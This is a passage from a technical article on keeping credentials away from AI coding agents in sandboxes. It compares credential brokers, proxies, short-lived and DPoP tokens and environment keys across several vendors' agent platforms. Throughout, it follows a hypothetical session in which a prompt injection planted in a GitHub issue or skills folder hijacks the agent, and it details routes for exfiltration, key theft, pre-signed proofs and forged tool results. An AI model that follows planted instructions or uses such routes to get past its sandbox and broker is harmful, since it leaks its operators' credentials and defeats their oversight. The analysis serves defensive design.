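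The limited mode blocked attempts to bypass the proxy in Pluto's tests. When the testers removed the proxy settings, the sandbox could not look up any domain names, and direct connections to public addresses timed out. But although the testers had allowed only GitHub's API, the proxy's list of permitted hosts contained six more, including Anthropic's own API, a staging server and the error-reporting service Sentry. Any program in the sandbox could read that list, so an attacker would know which destinations to try.

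### When the customer hosts the sandbox

The provider can also run the loop while someone else runs the sandbox. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes an arrangement in which Anthropic queues each session, and a worker program on the customer's side claims it, runs the tool calls that Claude requests and posts the results back. The customer can run the worker on its own machines or use a sandbox company such as Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel.

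*Build a Claude Managed Agent with Vercel Sandbox* (Zhou, 2026) gives a worked example close to the two-part design of a microVM and a broker. When a session starts, Anthropic notifies a small program on Vercel, which claims the session and starts a new microVM for it with a one-hour limit. Inside the microVM, a program called the runner listens for tool calls, carries them out and returns the output. The runner needs a key to contact Anthropic, but that key would work for every session in the queue, so Vercel keeps it outside the microVM. Vercel's firewall adds the key only to requests for this session or its entry in the queue, and blocks all hosts except Anthropic's API.

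An attacker with root in that microVM can't copy the key or use it on another customer's session. But the runner also uses this connection to read the session's past events, in case it missed a tool call while the machine was starting. The attacker can read the conversation so far in the same way, even though the log and the harness are on Anthropic's machines, and can also post false tool results. Zhou's guide explains how to build the system and does not report any attacks on it.

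Self-hosting also removes some of the protection that Anthropic's cloud provides. Customers can't attach a GitHub repository to a self-hosted session, so they have to arrange Git access and keep the token safe themselves. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, customers who want placeholders in a self-hosted sandbox can run a proxy that swaps them for the real credentials. Under Anthropic's security model for self-hosted sandboxes, customers are also responsible for restricting network access, hardening the sandbox image and isolating tools from each other.

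"Self-hosted" can also mean that the customer runs the harness. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* describes a separate product that starts a whole Claude Code process on the customer's machine for each session, while Anthropic runs the model and stores the transcript. An attacker who compromises a session therefore also controls the agent loop. One long-lived runner can serve several sessions, each with its own copy of the repository. These copies keep developers' changes separate but are not a security boundary.

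Tools can still run somewhere unsafe when the harness is outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Architecture* describes a service in which OpenAI runs the harness and the customer chooses where commands run. The options include a remote sandbox, a Docker container and the customer's laptop, where commands may be able to access the user's own keys.

### The model still reads hostile text

None of these arrangements prevents prompt injection. Even when the harness runs on another machine, it still fetches the GitHub issue at minute 12 and sends its text to the model. If the model follows the instructions planted in the issue, the harness passes on the harmful tool call like any other.

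Hostile text can arrive before the task begins. When a customer attaches a repository to a Managed Agents session, the service also loads any skills (packaged instructions for the agent) from the repository's `.claude/skills` folder. Someone who can get a file into that folder can therefore give the model instructions without planting them in an issue.

An external harness can also send calls to tools that run outside the sandbox. Pluto Security warns that custom tools run in the customer's own application, where the sandbox, network limits and vault do not protect them. If such a tool can issue refunds, a hijacked agent can request one, and the application has to check whether the refund is allowed.

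Managed Agents' web tools run on Anthropic's servers, and in June 2026 the sandbox's list of permitted hosts did not apply to them. An agent in a locked-down sandbox might have been able to leak data by putting it in the URL of a page it asked to fetch, if the tool accepted URLs the agent had made up. Anthropic has since applied the list to these tools in limited mode.

An approval step in an external harness can stop some harmful calls, and an attacker inside the sandbox can't remove it. Pluto found that Managed Agents required approval by default for MCP tools but not for shell commands. In the failing-test session, a planted command would therefore have run without anyone seeing it first.

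## How can an agent use a credential it never holds?

Wherever the harness runs, tools inside the sandbox still have to authenticate to outside services. In the failing-test session, the agent uses `curl`, `git` and GitHub's `gh` program to read the issue and push its fix, and each request to GitHub must carry a valid token. The broker adds the token after the request leaves the microVM, so the tools work as usual.

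Tracekit Box is a good example to examine in detail because Ghosh describes every check and the order they run in. Docker Sandboxes, which is much more widely used, works on the same principle with some differences.

### One request to GitHub

When starting the session, the developer tells Box where on the host machine to find the token, which hosts may receive it and which header may carry it. (Headers are the labelled lines at the start of a web request, and tokens usually go in the one named `Authorization`.) Inside the microVM, the variable that would normally hold the token contains a placeholder, `tkbox_GH_` followed by 32 hexadecimal digits. Box also rejects any project file, environment value or command line that contains the real token.

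At minute 12, the agent runs `curl` to fetch the issue from `api.github.com`.

1. `curl` puts the placeholder in the `Authorization` header as if it were the token. The microVM has no network card, so `curl` sends its traffic to a small forwarder in the guest, which passes it over vsock to a proxy on the host. This proxy is the broker. The opening message requests a connection to `api.github.com` on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic.
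2. The proxy finds the name on the session's allowlist, looks up its IP address and checks that the address is not a forbidden one. Once a separate policy program has approved the connection, the proxy connects to that address.
3. `curl` begins setting up an encrypted connection with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. The proxy checks that the server name in `curl`'s first TLS message is also `api.github.com`.
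4. The proxy then answers in GitHub's place. It presents a certificate for `api.github.com` from a certificate authority (CA) that Box created for this microVM alone. `curl` accepts the certificate because the guest received the CA's public certificate at start-up and trusts it.
5. The proxy can now read the request. It finds the placeholder in the right header of a request to the right host, and replaces it with the real token.
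6. The proxy sets up a second encrypted connection, this time with GitHub. It verifies GitHub's genuine certificate against the host's list of trusted authorities and sends the request.
7. GitHub's reply returns through the proxy, which overwrites any copy of the token in it and passes the rest to `curl`.

An attacker with root in the microVM can read the request `curl` wrote and the reply the proxy delivered, but not the token, which exists only on the host and at GitHub, in steps 5 to 7.

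Step 7 is necessary because some services repeat a request's headers in their error messages. Box searches the reply for the token as plain text and in percent-encoded, JSON-escaped, hexadecimal and base64 forms. It replaces each copy with filler of the same length, so the reply still matches its declared size. This search can't catch every altered form of the token. Microsandbox, the maker of another microVM sandbox, also warns users that an approved destination could send back or misuse the credential it receives.

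### One host and one header

An attacker can copy the placeholder to another server but can't use it there, because the broker replaces it with a token only in requests to the hosts the developer chose.

Box replaces the placeholder with the real token only in the chosen header, and blocks the request if the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read. If the broker replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request to `api.github.com`, the attacker could post it as a comment on a public issue, and GitHub would publish the real token.

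Docker narrowed its rules for custom secrets during 2026. Its *Credentials* page from May says the proxy replaces a custom placeholder anywhere in a request to the right domain, including the body. The current page, *Manage credentials*, says the proxy replaces it only in particular headers.

Some services expect the token in the URL instead. Telegram's bot API takes it in the path, and some Google services accept a key after the question mark. NVIDIA's *Providers* describes how the broker in OpenShell, NVIDIA's agent sandbox, replaces placeholders in both positions. The broker also supports Basic authentication, which Git uses over HTTPS. The client joins a user name and password and encodes them in base64, so a search for the plain placeholder would not find it. The broker therefore decodes the header, replaces the placeholder and encodes the header again. It rejects any request that contains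 a placeholder it can't resolve.

For its built-in services, Docker's proxy overwrites the authentication header on every HTTPS request to a matching domain, whatever the sandbox put there, so it doesn't need a placeholder. Any program in the sandbox can therefore make authenticated requests to GitHub without first finding one. This makes little difference against an attacker who controls the session, who could read a placeholder anyway. The sandbox still has a dummy value such as `proxy-managed`, because some tools won't start without a key.

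Placeholders are more useful when a session has two credentials for the same host. The proxy in LangChain's LangSmith sandboxes can select the credential by the request's path or by a placeholder in a request header.

Docker recommends supplying the GitHub token by running `gh auth token` on the host, which returns the token from the developer's own GitHub login. The token stays on the host, but the agent's requests have all the access of that login, which may cover far more than the one repository with the failing test.

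A session may also need a credential to use the broker. In a tutorial from ZenML, which makes software for running machine-learning workflows, the sandboxed worker holds a token that lasts for one run and gives access only to the proxy. Box gives each microVM its own proxy at the other end of its vsock connection, so the connection identifies the session.

### Which sandboxes keep credentials out

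Ghosh presents Box as unusual in keeping the key out of the sandbox. A table in the Tracekit Box paper marks four other agent sandboxes (E2B, microsandbox, OpenShell and Anthropic's sandbox-runtime) as not doing so. Ghosh knows of none among them that keeps credentials out while still letting the agent use them.

This is wrong about at least two of them. microsandbox's *Secrets* describes the same arrangement as Box's, in which the guest holds a placeholder such as `$MSB_GITHUB_TOKEN` and the host swaps it for the real value only when a request is going to an allowed destination. OpenShell's documentation also says that the agent never sees real credential values, and NVIDIA was describing its placeholders by May 2026, five months before the Box paper. E2B's documentation now also describes adding stored secrets to HTTPS requests outside the sandbox.

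### Why the route must be forced

Many programs read environment variables such as `HTTP_PROXY` and send their traffic through the proxy named there. But some programs ignore these variables, and an attacker can delete them with one command. As Loganathan explains in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (2026), agents often run code that nobody on the team wrote, so LangChain controls the sandbox's network directly.

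An attacker who bypasses the broker doesn't get the token, because a request sent straight to GitHub would carry only a placeholder, which GitHub would reject. For this reason, *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a gateway that authorises agents' tool calls, ranks a credential broker above a locked-down network as protection against tools that bypass the gateway. But the attacker could still upload the repository to their own server, which requires no token. The allowlist can block that upload only if all traffic has to pass through it.

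Box forces the route by giving the guest no other. A program that ignores the proxy settings can't connect to anything, which is safe but will occasionally puzzle a developer. Vercel's sandbox takes a more convenient approach, which Tuttle describes in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (2026). The host redirects all outgoing TCP connections and DNS queries through a firewall, so programs need no proxy settings. (TCP is the protocol that carries ordinary web traffic, and most other connections.)

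Docker combines the two methods. According to Docker, all outgoing TCP traffic passes through a proxy on the host, whether or not the program uses the proxy settings. But only the forward proxy, which programs reach through those settings, adds credentials. A program that ignores the settings is still subject to the network rules, but its requests to GitHub go out without a token.

Another option is to block connections at the system call. *AgentBouncer* (2026) lets a program connect only to its own machine or to the proxy, and denies every other `connect` call. The proxy then checks each request's method, URL and body, which aren't visible in the system call. In a microVM, the host would have to enforce such a rule, because an attacker may control the guest kernel.

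Data can leak through DNS queries even when all TCP traffic is forced through the broker. Box's guest can't make DNS queries. On the host, Box doesn't look up a name outside the allowlist until someone has approved the connection, because the query itself would deliver any data the attacker had put in the name. Vercel warns that a policy listing permitted address ranges but no domains leaves DNS unrestricted, even if all the ranges are private.

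### Addresses the broker must refuse

The broker can reach addresses that the microVM cannot, so an attacker may try to send requests through it, an attack called server-side request forgery. The best-known target is 169.254.169.254, where the major clouds run a metadata service that gives each virtual server its configuration, often including temporary credentials for the server's own cloud account. If the broker fetched those credentials for the session, the attacker might gain far more access than the GitHub token allows.

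The host's loopback addresses, which reach services on the host itself, and private addresses on a company's internal network are dangerous for the same reason. Databases and administration pages there often accept requests from any machine that can connect.

Box refuses all of these addresses, as well as the host's own, even if the allowlist includes them. It first converts alternative spellings, such as an IPv4 address written inside an IPv6 one. On many cloud servers, the public address belongs to the provider's network equipment and does not appear on the server itself, so Box can't discover it and the operator has to add it to the blocked list.

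Microsandbox and LangChain's proxy also block private and metadata addresses by default. In self-hosted installations, however, LangChain's proxy allows access to a private address if an allowlist entry matches it. An allowlist of `*:443`, meant to permit any secure website, would therefore also permit the company's internal sites.

The check has to cover the IP address as well as the hostname, because whoever controls a domain can point it at any address. LangChain's own lists don't resolve hostnames, so a rule that blocks an address range won't stop a request to a hostname that resolves to an address in that range. A separate block on private addresses catches the dangerous cases.

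The broker must then connect to the same address it checked. If it looked the name up again before connecting, an attacker who runs the domain's DNS server could answer the first query with a harmless public address and the second with 169.254.169.254. Box prevents this attack, called DNS rebinding, by looking up each name once and using that answer for both the check and the connection.

This protection can disappear if traffic passes through another proxy further along, such as the central one many companies use for all web traffic. When iron-proxy, another broker, forwards requests through a company's proxy, that proxy looks up the destination's address, so iron-proxy checks only the address of the company's proxy.

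### Matching the server name

One IP address often serves thousands of websites. A client tells the server which one it wants by putting the site's name in its first TLS message, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). The name is normally readable because encryption has not started yet.

An attacker could ask the broker for a connection to an allowed site, then name a different site in the SNI field of the first TLS message. If the same provider hosts both sites, its server may connect the session to the forbidden one. Box therefore requires exactly one server name and compares it with the host the client first requested. If the server requests that message again, Box repeats the check. Box also refuses a newer form of TLS that encrypts the first message, which can affect Chromium-based tools.

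A matching name is weaker evidence if the broker doesn't decrypt the connection. The encrypted web request also contains a host name, and a large hosting provider might use that one instead. A broker that decrypts the traffic can compare the two names. microsandbox's *TLS interception* notes that its comparison doesn't work on domains the user has exempted from decryption.

### Whose certificate authority?

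Whoever has a CA's private key can impersonate any website to the machines that trust that CA. The key must therefore stay out of the sandbox, and a separate CA for each session limits the damage if a key leaks. Vercel creates a CA for each sandbox and discards it when the sandbox stops. Cloudflare (2026) also creates one for each sandbox and keeps its key in a separate helper process. Box also restricts each CA to the exact hosts that have a credential, so a stolen key couldn't be used to impersonate any other site.

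microsandbox by default saves one CA on the host and uses it for every sandbox there, though a user can supply a different one. The sessions still can't read the key, but anyone who copied it from the host could impersonate websites to all of those sandboxes.

Some language runtimes and tools keep their own lists of trusted authorities, so adding the new CA to the guest's system-wide list doesn't make every program trust it. Cloudflare calls its automatic set-up a best effort. It checks the common locations on different Linux systems and sets environment variables for Node.js, `curl`, Git and Python's Requests library. The sandboxes in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) use a similar set-up and also need extra configuration for programs with their own lists.

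Decryption also exposes traffic to the broker that would otherwise be private, so by default Box decrypts only connections to hosts with a credential. For other allowed HTTPS sites, it has access to the host, port and server name but not the contents. Box therefore can't inspect what the session sends to those sites, but the session can't send the real token because it doesn't have it. The `inspect: all` option makes Box decrypt connections to every allowed site.

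In a simpler design, the agent sends its requests directly to a helper that holds the key, so nothing has to intercept them or impersonate the destination server. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security architecture for healthcare AI agents that works this way. The agent sends its model request to `localhost:8443`, where a helper container adds the key and forwards the request to Anthropic. This works well for model APIs because their client libraries usually let the developer change the server address. It is less practical for an agent that may run any tool, since each tool would need its own setting and some don't offer one. In a microVM design, the helper would have to run on the host.

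### Clients that reject the broker's certificate

Some programs accept only a particular certificate or key for a server, which is called certificate pinning. They reject the broker's certificate even if the system trusts its CA. Software updaters often do this, as do some vendors' client libraries. The usual solution is to exempt the site from decryption, but then the broker can't replace the placeholder with the real credential, so a pinned client can't use a brokered credential. Box's default setting causes fewer problems than `inspect: all` because it doesn't decrypt traffic to sites without credentials.

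Client certificates are harder to support because the client also has to prove its identity, using a private key during the TLS handshake. Interception splits the connection in two, so the proof never reaches the real server. microsandbox does not support client certificates through its proxy, and the project tells users to exempt hosts that require them from interception as well. The private key then has to be available in the guest, which the broker was meant to prevent.

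### HTTP/2, HTTP/3 and WebSocket

A broker can add a credential to a request only if it supports the version of HTTP that the request uses. Box supports only HTTP/1.1 on connections it decrypts. Most clients can fall back to that version, but gRPC, a system for calls between programs, needs HTTP/2, so it can't use a credential through Box. LangChain's proxy supports both versions.

HTTP/3 runs over UDP. Neither Box nor LangChain lets UDP traffic out of the sandbox, and Docker disables it by default. In a guide to inspecting traffic, the sandbox company Freestyle has the network reject UDP on port 443 so that clients switch to HTTPS over TCP.

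A WebSocket connection begins as an HTTP request and then becomes a two-way stream of messages. A broker can add a credential to the opening request, but removing it from the replies is difficult because they no longer have the structure of HTTP responses. Box avoids the problem by refusing WebSocket connections to any host with a credential. Docker's filter for custom secrets doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, so a service that repeated the secret in one would reveal it to the session.

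Reply cleaning also interferes with some ordinary downloads. If Docker's proxy has inserted a custom secret, it returns an error instead of a partial response, which a client might request to resume an interrupted download. It does this because a token could be split across two partial responses, leaving too little in either for the proxy to recognise.

### Requests that carry a signature

Clients of Amazon's cloud services sign each request with a secret key, using a scheme called Signature Version 4, and send the signature instead of the key. Amazon then checks the signature. A client that signs with a placeholder key produces an invalid signature, and the broker can't swap in the real key because the placeholder isn't in the request.

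The broker therefore has to sign the request again. LangChain gives the sandbox dummy AWS keys so that Amazon's tools will run, discards the signature they produce and signs with the real key on the host. It does this only for Amazon address formats it recognises, because the signature covers details such as the service and region. LangChain can also use temporary credentials from a role in the customer's AWS account, and the session can then do anything the role permits. LangChain warns that mounting a storage folder read-only in the sandbox does not prevent writes through Amazon's API.

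Google Cloud needs a different method. LangChain keeps the service account's key outside the sandbox, uses it to obtain an access token and puts the token in each request. This works for the `gcloud` program and direct HTTPS calls, but Google's client libraries fail because they normally look for credentials in other places and find none in the sandbox.

Docker's page from May listed AWS among its built-in services, for Amazon's Bedrock model service, but the current list doesn't include it.

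### SSH and databases

SSH also relies on signatures, so the broker has nothing to swap. By default, Docker forwards the host's ssh-agent into the sandbox. The key stays on the host, but the attacker in the failing-test session could log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network rules allow. Docker also supports signing commits this way, so if the developer's signing key is loaded, a malicious commit could carry their valid signature.

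In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) reject ssh-agent forwarding because it is hard to limit what a program does with the signatures. Their broker runs the SSH command itself, and only for an approved server and user. The command must start with an approved prefix and have a limited number of arguments. The broker also checks the server's identity key against a stored copy. The agent gets back only the output, up to a maximum size. But tools that expect ssh-agent have to change. CapSeal also assumes that the attacker doesn't have root on the broker's machine, so the broker would have to run outside the microVM to withstand a session compromise.

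Box supports no SSH at all, which means that any Git traffic has to use HTTPS.

Databases such as PostgreSQL have their own login protocols, usually on their own ports. LangChain lets these connections through unchanged if the network rules permit them. Earendil Works likewise states that its Gondolin sandbox doesn't replace placeholders in direct TCP connections. In both cases, a program in the sandbox can log in with a database password only if the password is in the sandbox too. *sproxy (secure proxy)*, a small open-source broker, keeps the password outside. It provides an endpoint for each database, gives the session the endpoint's address in an environment variable, and makes the real connection itself, by default over TLS with a verified certificate. A broker that works this way has to implement the protocol of each kind of database it supports.

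### What the broker costs

A request through a broker makes an extra hop and, if the broker decrypts it, needs two encrypted connections instead of one. Ghosh has not benchmarked Box's proxy, and the figures for other systems vary widely because they measure different amounts of work.

Jin and colleagues report the lowest added delay. Their broker raised the median time of an HTTP request from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds, but the test server was on the same machine, so the result excludes internet delays. In *Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF* (2026), Envoy, a general-purpose proxy, accounted for an average of 3.4 of the 7.2 milliseconds each request took. That test applied a very simple routing rule to a busy application made of many small services.

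Evaluating a detailed policy takes longer. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) applied the same rules inside the agent's program and at a proxy on its outgoing traffic. The median time, including making and recording the decision, was 39.5 milliseconds inside the program and 54.7 at the proxy. Most of the difference came from the proxy itself, since the gap was still 12.9 milliseconds for denied calls, which the proxy did not forward.

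Creating a new credential for each operation adds even more delay. The broker in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) does this and runs several checks, which together add 28.2 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes (a system for managing containers) and 136.9 milliseconds to a change in AWS security settings.

Capsem's *Performance Results* reports request times for a design like Box's, over the full route from the guest through vsock to a decrypting proxy on the host and out to the internet. The median for 50 requests to Google's home page was 54.3 milliseconds. There was no direct request for comparison, so we can't tell how much of that time the proxy added. Capsem attributes the slowest results mostly to the internet and to setting up connections.

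An agent often waits several seconds for each response from its model, so an extra 50 milliseconds on a call to GitHub would hardly be noticed. The delay could add up when installing a project's packages, which may involve hundreds of small downloads. A broker can reduce this delay by not decrypting traffic to package sites, or by running close to the sandbox. Infisical, which makes a broker called Agent Vault, recommends putting it in the same private network as the agent.

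The larger drawback is the complexity of the broker's software. A simple network filter needs little more than a destination's name and address, but a broker has to interpret complete requests and replies in every protocol it supports. An attacker may control what it reads. In Box, the proxy takes up about 4,600 of the project's 25,600 lines of code, with almost as many lines of tests. Because that code handles the real token, a parsing mistake can send the token to the wrong place.

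## Is a short-lived token inside the session good enough?

A broker that adds the credential to every request has to support every protocol the agent's tools use. Minting a short-lived token avoids this. The broker obtains a token that expires after a few minutes and gives it to the session, and the agent calls GitHub directly. An attacker who steals the token can use it only until it expires.

### Three ways to lend a credential

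*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes three models and recommends minting as the main one. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards.

Tracekit Box uses the proxy model. In the minting model, the broker uses a long-lived credential to get a narrower, short-lived token from the service, and gives that token to the agent. The remaining model is for services that offer only long-lived credentials. The broker gives the agent the credential itself and schedules it to be revoked at the end of the task or at a set time. If the revocation fails, the credential keeps working indefinitely.

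Services issue tokens in different ways. On GitHub, a company can register a GitHub App, an integration with its own identity, and the app can obtain "installation tokens" limited to particular repositories. Amazon's Security Token Service issues temporary keys for a role, which is a named set of permissions. In OAuth token exchange, a more general method, a program sends a token it already has to an authorization server and gets back a different one that may allow less, expire sooner or work at another service.

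Hartman compares the models as follows:

| | Proxy | Minted token | Long-lived credential, revoked later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent holds a real credential | Never | Temporarily | Until revocation |
| Added delay | High, because each call makes two hops | Low, because minting happens once | None |
| Single point of failure | Yes | No | No |
| Works with any service | Yes | Only if the service issues short-lived tokens | Yes |
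| Damage from a theft | Minimal | Limited by the token's lifetime | Full until revocation |
| Recommended use | Services that can't check who is presenting a token | Main model | Old services with no alternative |

Hartman prefers minting mainly for practical reasons. The broker doesn't have to carry the traffic or understand each service's requests and replies, and the large cloud providers already mint tokens on a huge scale.

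Two of the advantages in the table seem smaller than they first appear. A proxy adds little delay compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. Minting tokens also depends on the broker being available. In Hartman's design, the broker issues no tokens while its credential store or audit log is down, so a session with 15-minute tokens would lose access within 15 minutes. The token requested in Hartman's example lasts only 60 seconds.

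### What became of the draft

Hartman is the draft's only author, and as of August 2026 it had no IETF working group behind it, so its recommendation to mint tokens is one expert's opinion, not an IETF position. The draft was still in its first version and was due to expire on 30 September. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months unless their authors renew them, so expiry is weak evidence about a draft's merits.

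The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted a different text, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by people at six companies, including OpenAI and Amazon. In the July version, Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials and call fixed API keys an antipattern for agent identity. They also require that the language model have no access to credentials. An agent with a shell can read whatever its sandbox holds, so a coding agent could hardly meet that requirement with a readable token in its microVM. On the group's mailing list, Bu (2026) suggested a related measure, separating the component that uses credentials from a planner that a prompt injection might take over.

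*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) calls Hartman's design the closest to its own but chooses the proxy. The agent gets a token that works only at the broker, which makes the call and returns the response. Sweeney recommends a token lifetime of 15 minutes, with a maximum of one hour, and requires the broker to cancel a revoked token within one second. The paper is also an individual's draft.

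Sweeney also describes a weakness in token exchange that came to light in February 2026. An exchange request can include one token for the user and another for the program acting on the user's behalf. A compromised intermediary can combine a user token from one task with a program token from another. The authorization server may then issue a properly signed token recording a delegation that never happened. Sweeney proposes that the broker sign a receipt naming both agents and both tokens each time one agent delegates to another.

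### The case for the proxy

Posta argues in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* that Hartman's preference is backward for most companies today. Most services accept a token from anyone who presents it, so a 15-minute token stolen from the failing-test session works on the attacker's own computer until it expires. Posta works on agentgateway, a proxy product, and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But Hartman lists the same weakness, that the agent temporarily holds a real credential.

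Posta also points out that a broker often can't mint the token it needs. A company's login system can't exchange one of its own tokens for a user's GitHub, Slack or Salesforce token. The user has to approve access in a browser, and the broker has to store the resulting token. This is less of a problem for the failing-test session, because a GitHub App can mint installation tokens without a user's token. The agent would then push its fix as the app, not the developer.

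Minting also means the broker no longer checks each request. It approves a token once, and whoever holds the token can then do anything its permissions allow. If an attacker uses the token from their own computer, the sandbox's network rules don't apply and the broker doesn't log the requests. Hartman suggests preventing agents from bypassing the broker with firewall rules that block direct connections to the services it covers, but these rules would also block the direct calls that minting is meant to allow.

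A broker can use short-lived tokens without giving them to the session. Posta's gateway exchanges a token that identifies the caller for one that the service accepts. It adds the new token to the outgoing request, so the agent never receives it.

### Tokens that only one key can use

Hartman addresses token theft with a sender-constrained token, which works only for someone who also has a particular private key. The method is DPoP, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues define in the IETF standard *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449).

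1. The client creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. When it asks for a token, it includes a proof, which is a short message that contains the public key and that the client signs with the private key.
2. The authorization server issues a token linked to that public key.
3. For every request to the service, the client signs a new proof. It contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the token.
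4. The service checks the signature and the contents of the proof, and confirms that the token is linked to the same key. If anything doesn't match, it refuses the request.

A token that leaks on its own, perhaps in a log or an error message, is then useless. This only works if the service checks the proof. Otherwise, the token is an ordinary bearer token. According to Posta, services do no such check for API keys, GitHub's personal access tokens, or the great majority of tokens for online business software.

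When a service doesn't support DPoP, Hartman's full design sends the request through a proxy, which checks the proof and adds the real credential. If Posta is right about how few services support DPoP, most requests would go through the proxy in Hartman's design too, which would narrow the disagreement considerably. Posta gives no count of services, though. The minimum version of Hartman's design includes minting but not DPoP, so an operator who stops there gives agents ordinary bearer tokens.

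### An attacker who can use the private key

DPoP protects much less against an attacker inside the session. In Hartman's design, the agent creates the key pair, so the private key is in the microVM's memory. From minute 12, an attacker with root can copy the key and the token and use both from anywhere until the token expires. Hartman acknowledges that stealing both defeats the protection. The attacker could also create a key pair on another machine and have the session request its next token for that key.

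The operator could instead keep the private key in a hardware module, or in a program on the host, that signs proofs but never releases the key. Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker running code in the client can still obtain new proofs while the client is online and use them with the token on a different machine. ssh-agent has the same limit.

The attacker can even prepare for the end of the session. The client chooses the time written in each proof, so at minute 59 the attacker could request a batch of proofs dated minutes 61 to 74. Each proof works for only one method and address, but it doesn't cover the request body, so the attacker can decide later what to send. Each proof also includes a hash of an existing token, so the batch becomes useless when that token expires.

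A service can prevent this by requiring every proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service chose. Proofs prepared in advance then stop working once the service no longer accepts the old value. With such a service and a key held on the host, the attacker's access ends soon after the session does. But this setup requires the operator to run a trusted program outside the microVM that takes part in every request, which is most of what minting was supposed to avoid.

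### When the stolen access ends

In the failing-test session, suppose the broker issues 15-minute tokens on request until minute 60. Starting at minute 12, the attacker can keep requesting tokens. The last one, issued just before minute 60, expires just before minute 75, so access can continue for up to one token lifetime after the session ends. With a proxy, access ends at minute 60 because the attacker has no credential to use outside the session.

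Hartman's tokens are not renewable, but this doesn't shorten the attack. To get another token, a session must prove its identity again with a certificate or signed token that lasts an hour by default. An attacker who controls the session can present that identity as easily as the agent can.

The result is different if one token leaks but the attacker never controls the session, for example because the agent pastes it into a message at minute 12:

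| What the session holds | One copy leaks at minute 12 | Attacker controls the session from minute 12 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed API key | Works until someone revokes it | Works until someone revokes it |
| 15-minute bearer token | Works until minute 27 at the latest | Works until minute 75 |
| One-hour GitHub installation token | Works until minute 72 at the latest | Works until minute 120 |
| 15-minute DPoP token, with its private key in the session | Useless without the key | Works until minute 75 |
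| Placeholder, with a proxy outside | Useless outside the session | Access ends at minute 60 |

The GitHub row matters most here because GitHub installation tokens always last one hour. If the session can request a new token at any time, an attacker may keep access for an hour after the microVM is gone. If the broker issues only one token, at the start of a 60-minute session, the token expires when the session ends.

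The broker could also revoke each token when the session ends, since GitHub (2020) added a way to revoke installation tokens through its API. Hartman warns that revocation is not always immediate, because services may cache an earlier approval or miss the revocation message during a network failure. If the revocation request never reaches GitHub, the token lasts its full hour.

Token lifetimes also affect how quickly an operator can stop an attack. If someone notices the attack at minute 20 and shuts down the microVM and its broker, an attacker who relied on a proxy loses access immediately. A stolen 15-minute token could still work until minute 35, and a stolen installation token until minute 80.

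A short-lived token is far better than a fixed key, especially against a single leak. It is reasonable where a proxy can't carry the traffic, as with programs that reject the broker's certificate. The token should cover only what the task needs, and the broker should revoke it afterwards. For ordinary HTTPS requests to GitHub, the proxy is better than a short-lived token because an attacker has less time and can't act from another machine.

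### The key that connects the sandbox to its service

Even when a broker protects the GitHub token and the model key, the sandbox may hold another secret. If the harness runs elsewhere, the program that carries out its commands often authenticates with a key kept in the sandbox.

OpenAI calls its version of the program the executor. According to OpenAI, it registers using a session's environment ID and an "environment key", then waits for commands. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* says that code written by the agent can read this key. The key remains readable even in OpenAI's example of a sandbox whose other credentials go through an external proxy.

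The environment key can only connect environments, so a thief can't use it to call a model, start a session or open the customer's vaults. But a thief who also has the session's environment ID could try to connect a different computer as that session's sandbox. If OpenAI accepted the connection, the thief would receive the harness's commands and could send back false results. An attacker who already controls the sandbox gains little from this.

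The greater risk is to other sessions. Each session has its own environment ID, but the key belongs to the project and the user or service account that owns the session, so one key can serve many sessions. Someone who stole the key and learned another session's environment ID might be able to impersonate that session's sandbox. The key doesn't expire when the session ends, so the customer has to replace or revoke it. OpenAI recommends a dedicated project for each application or workload, which should limit how many sessions a stolen key could affect.

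Anthropic's environment key for self-hosted sandboxes, which Vercel keeps outside the microVM, permits more. Anthropic says the key's holder can poll the whole queue and submit results to sessions. A thief therefore doesn't need to know a session's ID and can wait for the next session, which may belong to another user. Daytona, a sandbox company, says in its set-up guide that the key also authenticates requests to stop work and to read the stream of session events.

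Anthropic advises customers who run untrusted code to create a separate workspace and environment for each trust boundary, so that a key reaches only one user's sessions rather than a shared pool. Revoking a key takes effect on the worker's next request, but the customer has to notice the leak because Anthropic can't. Anthropic also advises customers to keep the broader Claude API key, which they use to create sessions, off the worker's machine because the agent's tool calls could read it there.

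Each queue item can include a secret for that session alone, which the worker uses instead of the environment key. If a trusted program outside the microVM claims the session and passes in only this secret, an attacker inside never sees the environment key, which gives access to the whole queue.

### A cloud role inside the guest

Amazon's newer service, Lambda MicroVMs, gives each session a Firecracker microVM for up to eight hours. A customer can attach an execution role, which lets programs in the microVM use other AWS services. The programs get temporary credentials for the role from a metadata service.

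AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* shows how the execution role can expose a longer-lived secret. The customer keeps the Anthropic environment key in AWS Secrets Manager. The program that starts the microVM passes in only a reference to the key, and code inside the microVM uses the execution role to read the key.

If the failing-test session ran this way, the attacker could request the role's temporary credentials at minute 12, use them to read the environment key and send the key out. The role's credentials would expire, but the environment key would keep working until the customer revoked it. A short lifetime gives little protection if the token can fetch a secret that lasts longer. Sending the key out would be easy because Lambda MicroVMs have open internet access by default.

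The attacker could also do anything else the role allows, which might include reading a storage bucket or every secret in the account. They could copy the role's credentials to another machine and use them there until they expire, unless the customer's AWS policies restrict where the credentials work.

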